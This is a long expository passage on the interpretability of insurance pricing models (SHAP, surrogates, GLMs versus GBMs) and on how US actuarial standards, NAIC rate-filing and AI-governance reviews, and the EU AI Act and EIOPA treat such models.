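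Software such as *shapr* (2025) calculates conditional SHAP values, which fill in missing facts with values that plausibly fit the known ones. Suppose a model charges 20-year-olds $600 and 50-year-olds $400 and ignores driving experience. The average price is $500, and the usual method attributes the young customer's extra $100 entirely to age. The conditional method attributes $50 to age and $50 to experience, because having only two years' experience indicates that the customer is young. The usual method is better for finding out whether the model uses a factor, and the conditional method is better for finding out what a factor indicates about the price. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that importance measures built on these two approaches often give drastically different results when factors are highly correlated.

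### Different answers about the same model

Two methods can also disagree about a single fitted model. In the life insurance study, the H-statistic for age and time since purchase was 0.187, which suggested a noticeable interaction, but a SHAP analysis showed only a slight one, at the extremes of both factors. Baeder and colleagues suspected that the H-statistic was inflated by combinations of factors that no real customer could have. A more direct test would be to refit the GBM with that interaction forbidden, which common software allows, and see whether the predictions get worse.

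Even SHAP alone can produce different explanations of the same prediction when run twice. For models other than trees, programs usually estimate SHAP values from a sample of factor sets and reference customers. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated such estimates on credit, income and diabetes data. For a neural network trained on 45,000 credit records, with 100 random reference customers per run, two runs on the same model and the same person's prediction produced different leading factors 42.9% of the time. On the two smallest data sets, the most common leading factor ranked first in about 96–97% of runs.

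Condensing the reference customers into a few typical ones made the runs more alike, but it often produced a different top three factors from the full data. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is right. An insurer with a GBM can avoid much of the sampling error by using TreeSHAP, but it should still fix and record the set of reference customers, and test whether another set changes the leading factors.

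### Equally accurate models with different reasons

In the portfolio of 20- and 50-year-olds, one model could set prices by age alone and another by driving experience alone. Every real customer would pay the same under either model, but SHAP would attribute $100 to age in the first and $100 to experience in the second. Each explanation would be faithful to its model, but the claims data cannot show which factor is responsible.

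*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how this happens inside a GBM. When two factors carry nearly the same information, a tiny numerical difference decides which one the first tree uses. That tree removes part of the shared pattern from the errors, and the remaining errors slightly favour the same factor in the next tree. Over thousands of trees, credit accumulates on a factor that was chosen first by chance.

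Researchers measured how consistently factors ranked across repeated runs, with higher scores meaning more agreement. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, the usual method, explaining the single best model, scored 0.958, and explaining one very large model scored 0.938. Averaging SHAP values over separately trained models raised the score to about 0.977. The gain was much larger on a breast cancer data set, from 0.376 to 0.925. Neither data set came from insurance, but a car's value, weight and engine power are correlated in a similar way. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models on each of 81 data sets and also found that the rankings of some factors differed substantially between models.

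An insurer can check whether the SHAP values are stable by retraining the GBM perhaps 20 times with different random seeds and comparing the results. If age and experience keep swapping ranks, the insurer can report one amount for both together. Averaging the SHAP values over the 20 models gives a steadier ranking, but the average does not explain the price if the insurer charges the price from only one model. The insurer could solve this by charging the average of the 20 predictions, because the averaged SHAP values explain the averaged prediction.

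### Surrogates that depart from the model

A surrogate is a readable model that an analyst trains to imitate a complex model's predictions. For example, an insurer could fit a Poisson GLM without an interaction term to the GBM's four prices. This surrogate would explain 97% of the variation in the GBM's prices, but every price would be off by $40, as with the rating grid. Its relativity for young drivers would be 1.78 whatever they drive.

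LIME, a widely used method, explains a model's prediction for a single customer by fitting a simple surrogate model that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures the gap between the original model f and the surrogate g, with weights π that favour similar customers, and Ω penalizes the surrogate's complexity. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings do not guarantee that the surrogate reproduces the prediction it is meant to explain.

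A high overall score is therefore a poor test of a surrogate. The insurer should compare the surrogate's price with the pricing model's price for each customer in a held-out sample and examine the largest gaps. A surrogate that is off by 10% for a whole group should not be used to explain that group's price.

### Do these tools remove the trade-off?

*An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability* (2019), a guide that the software company H2O.ai distributes, says that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "has been broken (and maybe it never really existed)". The claim in brackets is better supported, since readable models have come close to the accuracy of GBMs on several motor portfolios. But it is hardly an argument for explanation tools, and the guide's footnote cites Rudin, who argues against relying on them.

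Where a GBM is more accurate, the tools have not removed the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Lundberg and Lee begin their account of SHAP by conceding that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Unlike a table of relativities, a SHAP explanation can change with the reference customers, the treatment of correlated factors and the random seed used to train the model. Baeder and colleagues recommend these tools but write that no method makes a black box fully transparent and that none is sufficient alone.

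Explanation tools are good at exposing a model's faults, but an explanation can describe the model perfectly and still be wrong about the risk. In *From Explaining to Enabling*, Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026) trained a GBM on 57,832 flood insurance claims from Florida to predict damage as a share of the insured value. For one house, the prediction was 0.46. Changing the record to show a raised building lowered it to 0.38, while moving some of the contents upstairs instead lowered it to 0.31. They doubted that raising a house would help less, and suspected that the training data contained too few raised buildings (14%). The 80% upper bound they calculated for the damage after moving the contents was 0.56, higher than the original prediction, so the apparent benefit might not be real.

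The insurer can change one fact about a customer, run the model again and report the new price. For example, the young driver would pay $600 with an ordinary car. This answer is exact however complicated the model is, and the insurer does not have to choose a reference customer or divide the price difference among several facts. Baeder and colleagues used this approach to compare smokers with non-smokers, raising the customer's age with each year of the policy so that every invented customer could exist. Even a few hundred such comparisons would cover only a tiny part of what a GBM can do.

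## How to justify a pricing model under actuarial standards and in a US rate filing

In the United States, an actuary must justify a pricing model under the profession's standards, and the insurer must justify the resulting prices to the states where it sells policies. Neither the actuarial standards nor the NAIC's guidance forbids a GBM, but both raise questions about individual rating factors, and those questions are easier to answer from a table of relativities.

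### The actuary's duties

According to the Actuarial Standards Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the board has had sole authority since 1988 to adopt actuarial standards of practice (ASOPs), which describe what US actuaries should do and disclose. The three that matter most in pricing are ASOP 12 on risk classification, ASOP 56 on modeling and ASOP 41 on communications.

The Actuarial Standards Board's current ASOP 12, *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), tells actuaries to select characteristics that are related to expected outcomes, such as claim costs. An actuary can demonstrate the relationship by showing that past or reasonably anticipated claims vary with the characteristic. The evidence may come from statistics, clinical experience or expert opinion. Sometimes the actuary can infer the relationship. For example, an actuary may not need a study to show that people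 with seriously impaired, uncorrected vision are riskier drivers.

The actuary does not have to establish cause and effect. An insurer can therefore charge more in one town than another without knowing whether the higher claims there come from dangerous intersections, heavy traffic or car theft.

Several other duties in ASOP 12 are easier to carry out with a readable model. For example, the actuary should consider how characteristics depend on one another. Suppose drivers under 25 have 1.5 times as many claims as others, and so do drivers with less than three years' experience, mostly because they are the same people. If an insurer calculated the two relativities separately and multiplied them, it would charge a new 20-year-old driver 2.25 times the base rate. A GLM estimates both effects together, and anyone can check the product of the two relativities in the rating table.

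The actuary should also consider whether the results are reasonable, including whether rates form a consistent pattern from one class to the next. It is easy to see in a table of relativities if a worse claims record leads to a lower price. In a GBM, the pattern might hold on average but fail for owners of one type of car, so the actuary has to look for exceptions with methods such as ICE curves.

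Characteristics should also be objective. ASOP 12 contrasts "blindness" with "vision corrected to no better than 20/100", which an optician can verify. By the same test, "careful driver" would be a poor rating factor and "no at-fault claims in the past three years" a good one.

Under ASOP 56, the modeling standard that took effect in October 2020, an actuary who presents a model's results should understand its basic operation, major sensitivities and known weaknesses. For example, the actuary should know that a GBM's predictions are untested for combinations of age and driving experience that no customer has, but doesn't have to read the model's thousands of trees. If someone else built the model, such as a data vendor, the actuary should make a reasonable attempt to gain a basic understanding of it.

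Under ASOP 41, an actuarial report should describe the data, methods and assumptions clearly enough for another actuary in the same field to judge whether the work is reasonable. For a GLM, a list of relativities and standard errors provides much of this information. To judge a GBM, the other actuary would also need the training settings and test results, and probably a working copy of the model.

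The Actuarial Standards Board is revising ASOP 12 and ASOP 41. The proposed ASOP 12, *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, was open for comment until May 1, 2024, and the board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* still lists it as awaiting adoption. A third draft of ASOP 41 was open for comment until June 1, 2026. The current editions therefore still apply.

In the American Academy of Actuaries' *Proposed Revisions to ASOP No. 12* (2024), Brian Mullen, who chaired the drafting group, explains that the draft would widen the standard's scope to cover actuaries who develop, select, evaluate or give an opinion on any element of a classification system. The current edition covers designing, reviewing or changing such a system. The draft also lists "ease of explanation", simplicity and market acceptance among the practical matters an actuary should take into account.

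### Correlation, cause and a rational explanation

The current ASOP 12 and the NAIC white paper differ most on what justifies using a factor. ASOP 12 accepts a demonstrated correlation. The NAIC encourages reviewers to also ask for a rational explanation, meaning a plausible account of why the factor would affect the risk, though neither document requires proof of causation.

| Factor | Correlation | Rational explanation | Proof of cause |
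|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven per year | Claims rise with mileage | More time on the road gives more chances to crash | Probably possible |
| Driver under 25 | Claims are higher | Young drivers have had less practice | Difficult, because age and experience rise together |
| Unexplained vendor score above 70 | Claims are higher | None, unless the vendor discloses the inputs | Not possible without the inputs |

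If the data support these correlations, all three factors could pass the correlation test in the current ASOP 12, but an insurer using the vendor score would have difficulty meeting the NAIC's request.

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), an insurers' trade group, has objected to this request. It argues that state law requires price differences to reflect expected costs, and that a factor that predicts costs meets this requirement whether or not anyone can explain it. In its view, regulators who ask for more would be adding a requirement that legislators did not enact.

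Regulators respond that the white paper is only guidance. The NAIC states that nothing in it is intended to, "or could", change the legal standards for approving rates, and that its best practices do not create standards for filings. This answers the legal objection but not the practical one. If a department can withhold approval until it is satisfied, an insurer has good reason to answer questions even when the law does not strictly require it to.

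Asking why a variable should affect claims also helps insurers avoid relying on chance correlations. The NAIC warns that the growing supply of data may lead insurers to choose variables whose correlation with claims is spurious. Suppose a vendor sells an insurer 200 columns of data that have nothing to do with claims. If the insurer keeps every column that passes a significance test at the 5% level, it will keep about ten by chance. A reviewer can reject some of these without any calculation. For example, there is no plausible reason for the number of vowels in a street name to affect collisions.

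Insurers could reply that fresh data provide a better check. If the ten surviving columns passed by chance, the insurer should expect less than one to pass again when it tests them on new claims at the same 5% level. This works well for chance correlations, but it does not screen out a real, stable correlation that comes from something the insurer is not allowed to use, such as ethnicity.

A weakness of rational explanations is that people are good at inventing them. If old cars turn out to have more claims, an actuary can point to worn brakes, and if they have fewer, the actuary can say that people drive old cars less. An explanation adds very little if the actuary could also have explained the opposite result. The actuary could avoid this problem by writing down the expected direction of each effect before fitting the model, then telling the reviewer which predictions were wrong.

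The profession may be moving towards the regulators' position. Under the Actuarial Standards Board's draft, an actuary should have a "rational explanation" that the relationship between a characteristic and the risk is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary". The actuary would still not have to demonstrate a cause, and could rely on professional judgment where clear evidence is lacking. This is less demanding than the NAIC's standard, which calls for an explanation that an educated layperson can follow. If the board adopts the wording, insurers will find it harder to argue that regulators' requests are foreign to actuarial practice.

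### The overall rate level and the relativities

A rate filing usually contains the rating rules and tables, an actuarial memorandum and the supporting data. Under the NAIC's guidance, reviewers first look at the overall change in rates. Suppose an insurer expects a pure premium of $400 and needs an average premium of $550 to cover expenses and profit as well. If customers now pay $500 on average, the data support an overall increase of 10%.

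New relativities also affect total premium. Suppose 20% of an insurer's drivers are under 25, and it wants to raise their relativity from 1.40 to 1.45. The average relativity would rise from 1.08 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.40) to 1.09. To keep total premium the same, the insurer has to cut the base rate by 0.9%, because 1.08 ÷ 1.09 = 0.991. Young drivers then pay 2.6% more and everyone else pays 0.9% less. If the insurer adds the overall increase of 10%, young drivers pay 12.9% more and everyone else pays 9.0% more, and a reviewer who saw only the new relativities would miss most of that increase.

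Many insurers file relativities that differ from the model's estimates. The NAIC notes that a GLM in effect treats its data as fully credible, even in segments with little of it. The uncertainty in those segments shows up in the standard error but not in the relativity itself.

The standard error of the logarithm of a group's claim-frequency relativity is roughly 1 ÷ √(number of claims in the group) when the comparison group is much larger. If sports cars have an estimated relativity of 1.25 based on 100 claims, the standard error is 0.1 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.03 to 1.52. With only 25 claims, the interval runs from 0.84 to 1.85, so the data can't show whether sports cars should cost more or less to insure than other cars.

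One traditional remedy is to give the new estimate a weight Z and the current relativity a weight of 1 − Z:

Z = √(number of claims ÷ 1,082), up to a maximum of 1

By convention, 1,082 is the number of claims at which the observed count has a 90% chance of falling within 5% of its expected value. For 100 claims, Z is 0.30. If the current relativity is 1.10, the insurer would select 0.30 × 1.25 + 0.70 × 1.10 = 1.15. The NAIC observes that insurers do not typically weight GLM results this way, although some do. The lasso and other penalized regressions have a similar effect within the model.

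This is why the NAIC wants evidence that validates the rating plan as well as the model. Suppose the model correctly estimates a pure premium of $500 for sports cars, but the insurer files a relativity of 1.10 on a $400 base to attract their owners. The model would pass its tests, but the insurer would collect only $440 from each owner, and other customers or the insurer would have to cover the remaining $60.

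### Four levels of questions

The white paper's Appendix B contains a long list of items that a reviewer may want when an insurer files a GLM. The NAIC sorts them into four levels:

| Level | When a reviewer needs the information |
|---|---|
| 1 | To begin the review: the type of model, its purpose, data, variables and assumptions |
| 2 | To continue the review of all but the most basic models |
| 3 | When the first two levels have left a concern unresolved |
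| 4 | When serious concerns remain, and the reviewer has to examine the model's basic building blocks |

An insurer that wants a quick decision has good reason to include the first two levels in its original filing. The last two usually come up only if a reviewer asks.

One item covers why an increase in each predictor should raise or lower claim frequency, claim severity or whatever else the model predicts. If the insurer has no good explanation, the guidance suggests closer scrutiny, not automatic rejection. Another item covers statistical significance, measured by the p-value, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the observed one if the factor had no real effect. Reviewers should question p-values above 5%, although sound business judgment can sometimes justify keeping a factor. The sports-car relativity of 1.25 has a p-value of about 3% with 100 claims and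 about 26% with 25 claims.

For young drivers, an invented insurer might answer the main questions like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How do you define the factor? | Age of the main driver on the first day of the policy: under 25, or 25 and over |
| Where does it come from, and when do you update it? | The driving licence; recalculated at every renewal |
| How much data do you have? | 20,000 policy-years for drivers under 25 and 80,000 for others |
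| What do the claims show? | 1,500 claims (7.5%) against 4,000 (5%), with similar average costs |
| What does the model estimate? | 1.45, after allowing for car and territory; 95% interval of about 1.37 to 1.54 |
| What are the current and proposed relativities? | 1.40 and 1.45 |
| Why should age affect claims? | Young drivers have usually had less practice at recognizing and avoiding hazards |
| Whom does the change affect? | Before the overall increase, young drivers pay 2.6% more and others 0.9% less |

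A simple comparison of claim frequencies gives a ratio of 1.50. The reviewer can see that the model attributes part of this difference to cars and territories. The reviewer can also see that the current relativity of 1.40 lies inside the confidence interval, so the evidence supports the new figure but does not rule out the current one.

### Inputs that need a closer look

Some of the NAIC's other questions concern mistakes that a list of relativities does not reveal. For example, reviewers should find out how often the insurer updates each characteristic. If the insurer calculates a score only when a customer first buys a policy, someone whose score improves the following year may still be charged a relativity of 1.2 based on the old score, which adds $80 a year to a pure premium of $400.

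Reviewers should also ask how the insurer handles missing values. An insurer might treat everyone who leaves the mileage question blank as an average driver. If most of those people drive a lot, the model will underprice them and understate the effect of mileage. A separate level for "not stated" would reveal the difference, though the insurer would then have to explain why people who don't answer the question pay more.

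Another item concerns characteristics outside the model. Suppose half of the young drivers are good students with an expected cost of $540, and the other half have an expected cost of $660. A GLM that does not include school grades charges them all $600. If the insurer then gives good students a 10% discount, they pay $540, but the others still pay $600. Neither the original relativity nor the discount looks wrong on its own, but together they bring in an average of $570 for drivers who cost an average of $600. To fix this, the insurer has to raise the young drivers' rate to $660 and increase the discount to 18%.

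A GLM is harder to justify when it includes a score from another model, such as a vendor's, because its table of relativities shows the effect of the score but not how the score was calculated. The NAIC says filings with such scorecards often lack enough support for the weight of each variable, and it wants reviewers to understand the inputs to these sub-models too.

Confidentiality complicates rate filings. State law determines which parts of a filing the public can see, and insurers should assume that some or all of it might become public. A competitor can copy a published table of relativities much more easily than a GBM described only in general terms. A vendor may refuse to publish the formula behind its score. The department can often review the formula confidentially, but the policyholder whose premium depends on the score may never see it.

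### GAMs, penalized models and trees

The NAIC wrote the original list for GLMs in personal motor and home insurance, but it expects many of the items to apply to other models. It has since added appendices for other model types, including tree-based models and GAMs. Questions about data, prohibited characteristics and the effect on customers apply to these models with little change, unlike questions about coefficients.

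A GAM gives the reviewer a curve to examine instead of a coefficient. The insurer can file a chart of the curve with a confidence band, and a table of the values it will charge. Useful questions for the reviewer are how the insurer chose the amount of smoothing and whether five claims or 500 produced a bend at age 85.

A penalized GLM still has coefficients, but the ordinary formulas for p-values and confidence intervals no longer apply, because the penalty shrinks the estimates towards zero. The insurer should explain how it chose the strength of the penalty. It could also refit the model on random samples of its customers and report how often each factor stays in the model. A factor that stays in for 95 of 100 samples is easier to defend than one that stays in for 50.

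A GBM has no coefficients, so there is no p-value or relativity for being under 25. An insurer can instead file the number and depth of the trees, the importance of each factor, and partial dependence or ALE curves. The effect of being young can differ with every combination of the other factors, so a model with ten factors may contain thousands of different ratios between young and older drivers' prices. The insurer could report the spread of these ratios, for example that 80% of customers have a ratio between 1.3 and 1.7, and describe the customers outside that range.

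Reviewers also need to know that the prices customers pay match the filing. An examiner can recalculate a premium by hand from a rating table, but checking a GBM's prices requires the software, the exact version of the model and a set of test customers with known results. If the insurer retrains the model, even on the same data with a different random seed, some prices may change. The insurer should therefore keep the filed version unchanged and treat a retrained model as a rate change.

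A department without the staff for this work can use the NAIC's technical review service, in which NAIC specialists examine a model and report their findings. The state still decides whether the rates comply with its law, and its confidentiality rules still apply during the review. The service means that several states don't have to examine the same model separately, but a technical report can't settle whether a state should allow a factor that many of its residents consider unfair.

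### Approval before or after use

How much these questions matter depends on when a state can ask them. The NAIC groups state laws into several types. Under prior approval, an insurer generally cannot charge new rates until the department approves them or a legal deadline passes. Under file and use, it can charge them once it has filed them, sometimes after a short wait. Under use and file, it can charge them first and file soon afterward. Flex rating requires prior approval only for changes above a certain size, and some lines of insurance need no filing.

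Prior approval makes delay expensive. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million a year in motor premiums from annual policies that renew evenly through the year, and it needs a 10% increase. If questions about the model delay approval by three months, policies worth $25 million renew at the old rates, and the insurer loses $2.5 million in premium. It may prefer to drop a hard-to-explain factor that is worth much less than that. The NAIC reports that states with prior approval often already require answers to many of the white paper's items.

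In a file-and-use state, the same weak explanation may not delay the new rates, and the insurer may hear nothing for a year. But the department can object later, or examine the model during a market conduct examination, a review of how the insurer treats its customers. By then, thousands of people may have paid the disputed price, and the people who built the model may have left. The insurer should write the explanation when it builds the model, even if nobody will read it before the rates take effect.

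For an insurer that operates in both prior-approval states and other states, preparing one set of documents for the strictest reviewer is often cheaper than writing a different justification for each state. Prior-approval states can therefore have some influence over the models insurers use elsewhere.

### AI governance in examinations

Since 2023, regulators have also asked how insurers manage all their models together. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which state insurance departments can issue under their own authority. Under the bulletin, decisions made with AI must still comply with existing insurance law, and insurers are expected to have a written program for governing their AI systems. Colorado and New York have separate rules on testing for discrimination.

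The NAIC has since drafted the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of questions that examiners can use to check such programs. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that regulators dropped the earlier name, "AI Systems Evaluation Tool", to reduce confusion about its purpose. The supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Hilton, in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, described heavy criticism from trade groups when regulators committed to the pilot, which ten insurers were then due to join.

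Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began the pilot in March 2026. Papers from the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) show that some used the questions in examinations they had already planned, while others sent them out as a separate questionnaire. Version 5.0, which the group scheduled for a 30-day comment period in September, has four parts:

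| Exhibit | What it asks for | A motor insurer's possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each part of the business | Ratemaking: two GLMs, for claim frequency and severity, and one GBM that groups territories |
| B | The program for governing AI | Who approves models, who tests them and what the board receives |
| C | Details of high-risk models | Type, purpose, limitations, date of last test, monitoring and any regulatory action |
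| D | The data behind the models | Age and loss experience from the insurer's records, vehicle data from a vendor |

Examiners can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the insurer uses little AI. They can also shorten the questions to suit a narrow examination. The answers are confidential to the extent that state law allows, whereas a rate filing may become public.

### Is a GLM machine learning?

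The working group spent part of the summer considering whether GLMs belong in this exercise. On July 22, 2026, it heard a panel from actuarial organizations on GLMs and AI governance. Version 5.0 then described GLMs as one of many machine learning techniques, adding that they carry some risk of unfair discrimination, as other such techniques do, and need effective governance. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* presented the change as broadening the pilot's scope.

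Insurers have reason to object, because many have used GLMs for decades and states have already reviewed those models in rate filings. An insurer with 30 GLMs might have to add each one to an AI inventory, assess its risk and describe its testing, even though the relativities are already in a filed table. If examiners spend their time on that paperwork, they will have less time for models that no department has seen.

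The case for including GLMs is that either kind of model can harm customers in the same way. A relativity that is 10% too high overcharges the driver equally whether it came from a GLM or a GBM. Exempting GLMs would also make some pricing methods hard to classify. In the maidrr method, a GBM chooses the groups and a GLM sets the prices, so the exemption might leave the part of the work that most needs checking unreviewed.

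Version 5.0 is a partial compromise. Exhibit A counts GLMs in one column, generative and agentic models in another, and all other AI and machine learning models in a third. According to the NAIC's summary of the changes, the separate counts will show regulators whether a company uses only one type of AI, in which case they may be able to ask fewer questions.

However, these columns are a poor guide to interpretability. A GLM with a hundred interaction terms goes in the first column. A GAM or EBM that an actuary can review in 12 charts presumably goes in the third, along with an image-recognition neural network. To find the models that people cannot read, an examiner would also have to ask, for example, whether the insurer can list the complete effect of every input.

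### The new question on explainability

In Version 5.0, the narrative form of Exhibit B asks what the company does to keep its AI models explainable and transparent when they make or recommend decisions. The draft does not define "explainable" or "transparent". The checklist form of Exhibit B has no equivalent question, although it asks how the insurer ensures that vendors' systems are transparent. A company's answer may therefore depend partly on which form the state chooses.

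For a GLM, an insurer could answer by pointing to its filed relativities and the explanation of each one. For a GBM, it would have to say which explanation methods it uses, which reference customers it chose for the SHAP values and how it checks that the explanations are stable. For an image model, it would have to rely much more on test results, known limitations and human review. The question is the same for all three, but an examiner who accepted the image-model answer for a pricing GBM would be asking for much less than a reviewer of rate filings would.

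The supplement also leaves a gap in its treatment of risk by defining materiality as the dollar amount above which an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position would change. A regulator may accept the company's own threshold. A small overcharge on thousands of policies would hardly affect a large insurer's finances. Exhibit A partly addresses this by counting models with a direct consumer impact separately from those with a material financial impact. But insurers set the risk criteria for Exhibit C, so an examiner should check how a company classified its pricing models before relying on its list of high-risk ones.

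Written policies are also weak evidence that anyone follows them. At the working group's meeting on August 13, 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, said companies most often answer governance questions by saying a human is in the loop. He had seen little documentation of how they govern their AI, according to the NAIC's minutes. He suggested asking for examples in which a person challenged a model's result, changed it or stopped the process. Monitoring should also lead to action when performance gets worse.

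A pricing team could meet this standard by deciding in advance what would trigger a review. If a model predicts 900 claims a year for a segment, chance alone would produce a standard error of about √900 = 30. The insurer might investigate whenever the actual number exceeds 960, and record what it finds and changes. A bad winter could explain one such year, but a second would suggest that the relativity is too low.

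The supplement may still change. The working group's timetable allowed for a version 6.0 in October, with another 14 days for comments, and a vote on a final version at the NAIC's autumn meeting. The NAIC (2026) scheduled that meeting to begin in Dallas on November 14. States can add or remove questions in any version, so an insurer operating in several states may have to explain the same model in different ways.

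## What European supervisors ask of a pricing model

The Solvency II Directive, the EU's main law on insurers' finances and risk management, generally prohibits supervisors from requiring insurers to get their premium rates approved before using them. Supervisors can still examine the models behind the rates and how insurers control them. What they can ask for depends on the type of insurance and on whether the model counts as an AI system.

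### Finding the rules that apply

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Motor and home pricing are not on the list. For these, EIOPA's Opinion of August 2025 advises national supervisors on how to apply existing insurance law to AI. An insurer can find its position in this table:

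| | The model is an AI system | The model is not an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Life and health pricing | High-risk duties under the AI Act, plus insurance law | Insurance law |
| Motor and home pricing | Insurance law as EIOPA interprets it for AI, plus a few general duties under the AI Act | Insurance law |

The general duties are light. For example, insurers have to support their staff's understanding of AI and tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot.

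The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include accident, sickness and long-term care cover in "life and health insurance", along with life insurance that repays a loan if the borrower dies. They also cover a model that predicts medical costs for a whole risk group, if the insurer uses the result to set the group's premium. They exclude models that check health insurance claims, and models that help design a life insurance product without assessing anyone's risk.

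Many motor policies also pay a fixed sum if the driver is injured or killed, and EU law puts that kind of cover in the accident class. A model that prices the injury cover might therefore be high-risk even though the model for the rest of the policy is not. The draft excludes motor insurance without discussing policies that combine the two. An insurer could avoid the problem by charging everyone the same price for the injury cover, such as €15.

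The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a model that prices individuals is unlikely to qualify.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may still change. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the consultation would run until July 23, 2026, with a final version due by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, and the draft acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

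### What the AI Act requires for life and health insurance

The Act divides duties between a system's provider, which develops it, and its deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds its own pricing model is both. For example, a life insurer might train a GBM to predict death rates and base its premiums on the predictions.

Article 13 requires the model to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also requires instructions for use, which would go to the underwriters and might warn, for example, that the training data included only 200 people over 80.

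Article 11 requires technical documentation before the model goes into service, including the main design choices, the training data and the test results. The insurer must keep this documentation for ten years. The system must also log events automatically, so that someone can later trace how it operated.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge of the model be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. An underwriter could, for example, override an output based on an incorrect medical record. But wrong death rates, like wrong motor premiums, are hard to spot by eye, so the underwriter would also need an explanation of the output.

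None of these articles forbids a GBM or requires a list of relativities, and Article 13 does not define how much transparency is enough. Technical standards could eventually help, because the Act presumes that a system complies with its requirements if it meets the official EU standards for them. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

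This delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the date to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses, which include life and health insurance pricing. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. The duties start on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Models already in use when the duties begin are exempt until the insurer significantly changes their design. The Commission's drafts give two different cut-offs for this exemption. One passage uses the date when the duties begin, and another still gives August 2, 2026. For a life insurance model launched between the two dates, the amended Article 111(2) of the Act is a more reliable source than the drafts. It is also unclear what counts as a significant change. Adding a new factor to a GBM seems more likely to qualify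 than retraining the same design on another year of claims, but retraining can also change many customers' prices.

From December 2027, before life and health insurers first use a high-risk pricing model, they must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until January 15, 2027. Insurers will have to send the results to the authority that enforces the Act.

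The Commission has a related method for EU-funded AI researchers, as described in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). The method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels and does not average the ratings, so a low risk to privacy cannot offset a high risk of discrimination.

### Is a GLM an AI system?

The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions. A GLM arguably does this, because it estimates relativities from past claims and uses them to predict future ones. But the Commission's guidelines on the definition exclude some systems that can infer.

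In paragraph 42 of those guidelines, which EIOPA quotes, the Commission excludes from the definition systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression", because they do not go beyond "basic data processing". It adds that many years of established use may indicate that a system does not go beyond such processing.

The paragraph does not mention GLMs, and it describes optimization tools, whereas a pricing GLM predicts claims and affects what people pay. However, linear and logistic regression are both GLMs, and insurers have used other types for decades. It would be odd to exclude a logistic regression that predicts whether a customer will make a claim but include a Poisson regression that predicts how many. Excluding both seems the more natural reading, but the text is ambiguous.

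In its *AAE Note on EIOPA’s Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), the Actuarial Association of Europe suggested confirming that GLMs are traditional methods outside the definition. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarized the association's response to the Commission's draft in July 2026. By then the association wanted to exclude "transparent methods" in general, naming GLMs, GAMs, mortality tables and Cox models, which estimate the time until an event such as death.

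Transparency and long use are different tests that can give different results for the same model. An actuary can read every curve in an explainable boosting machine, which is a kind of GAM, but insurers don't have decades of experience with these models. GLMs are an old family of models, but people may be unable to follow one with dozens of overlapping interactions. The association also wants classification to depend on a system's autonomy and human oversight, not its statistical complexity. A GLM that updates prices automatically could then face stricter rules than a GBM whose results an actuary approves.

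Combined methods such as maidrr are harder still to classify. If a life insurer used a GBM only to choose the age bands for a GLM, it could argue that the GBM resembles the product-design tools that the Commission leaves out. A critic could reply that the choice of bands affects every applicant's premium.

Whether the high-risk duties apply to a life insurer could depend on whether its pricing model counts as AI. If GBMs count and GLMs don't, the insurer has a legal reason to prefer a GLM, even one that is hard to read. A motor insurer has much less at stake. EIOPA points out that insurance law already requires adequate and proportionate governance of mathematical models, whether or not they count as AI. In the US, the NAIC treats GLMs as machine learning in its draft questions for examiners.

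### Assessing the impact and choosing measures

EIOPA addressed its Opinion to national supervisors, and it creates no new legal requirements. It asks insurers to start by assessing how much harm a system could do. Relevant considerations for customers include:

- how many people the system affects, and whether some of them are vulnerable
- how sensitive the data are
- how far the system acts without human involvement
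- whether it could lead to discrimination
- whether the insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion

The insurer should also consider the risk to itself. A pricing error that is small for each customer can threaten the insurer's finances if the model sets most of its premiums.

The insurer then chooses measures in proportion to the impact. They fall into six areas: fairness and ethics, data governance, record keeping, explainability, human oversight, and accuracy and security. A model that sorts internal emails might need only a brief description and an occasional check, while one that prices compulsory cover for many customers needs much more.

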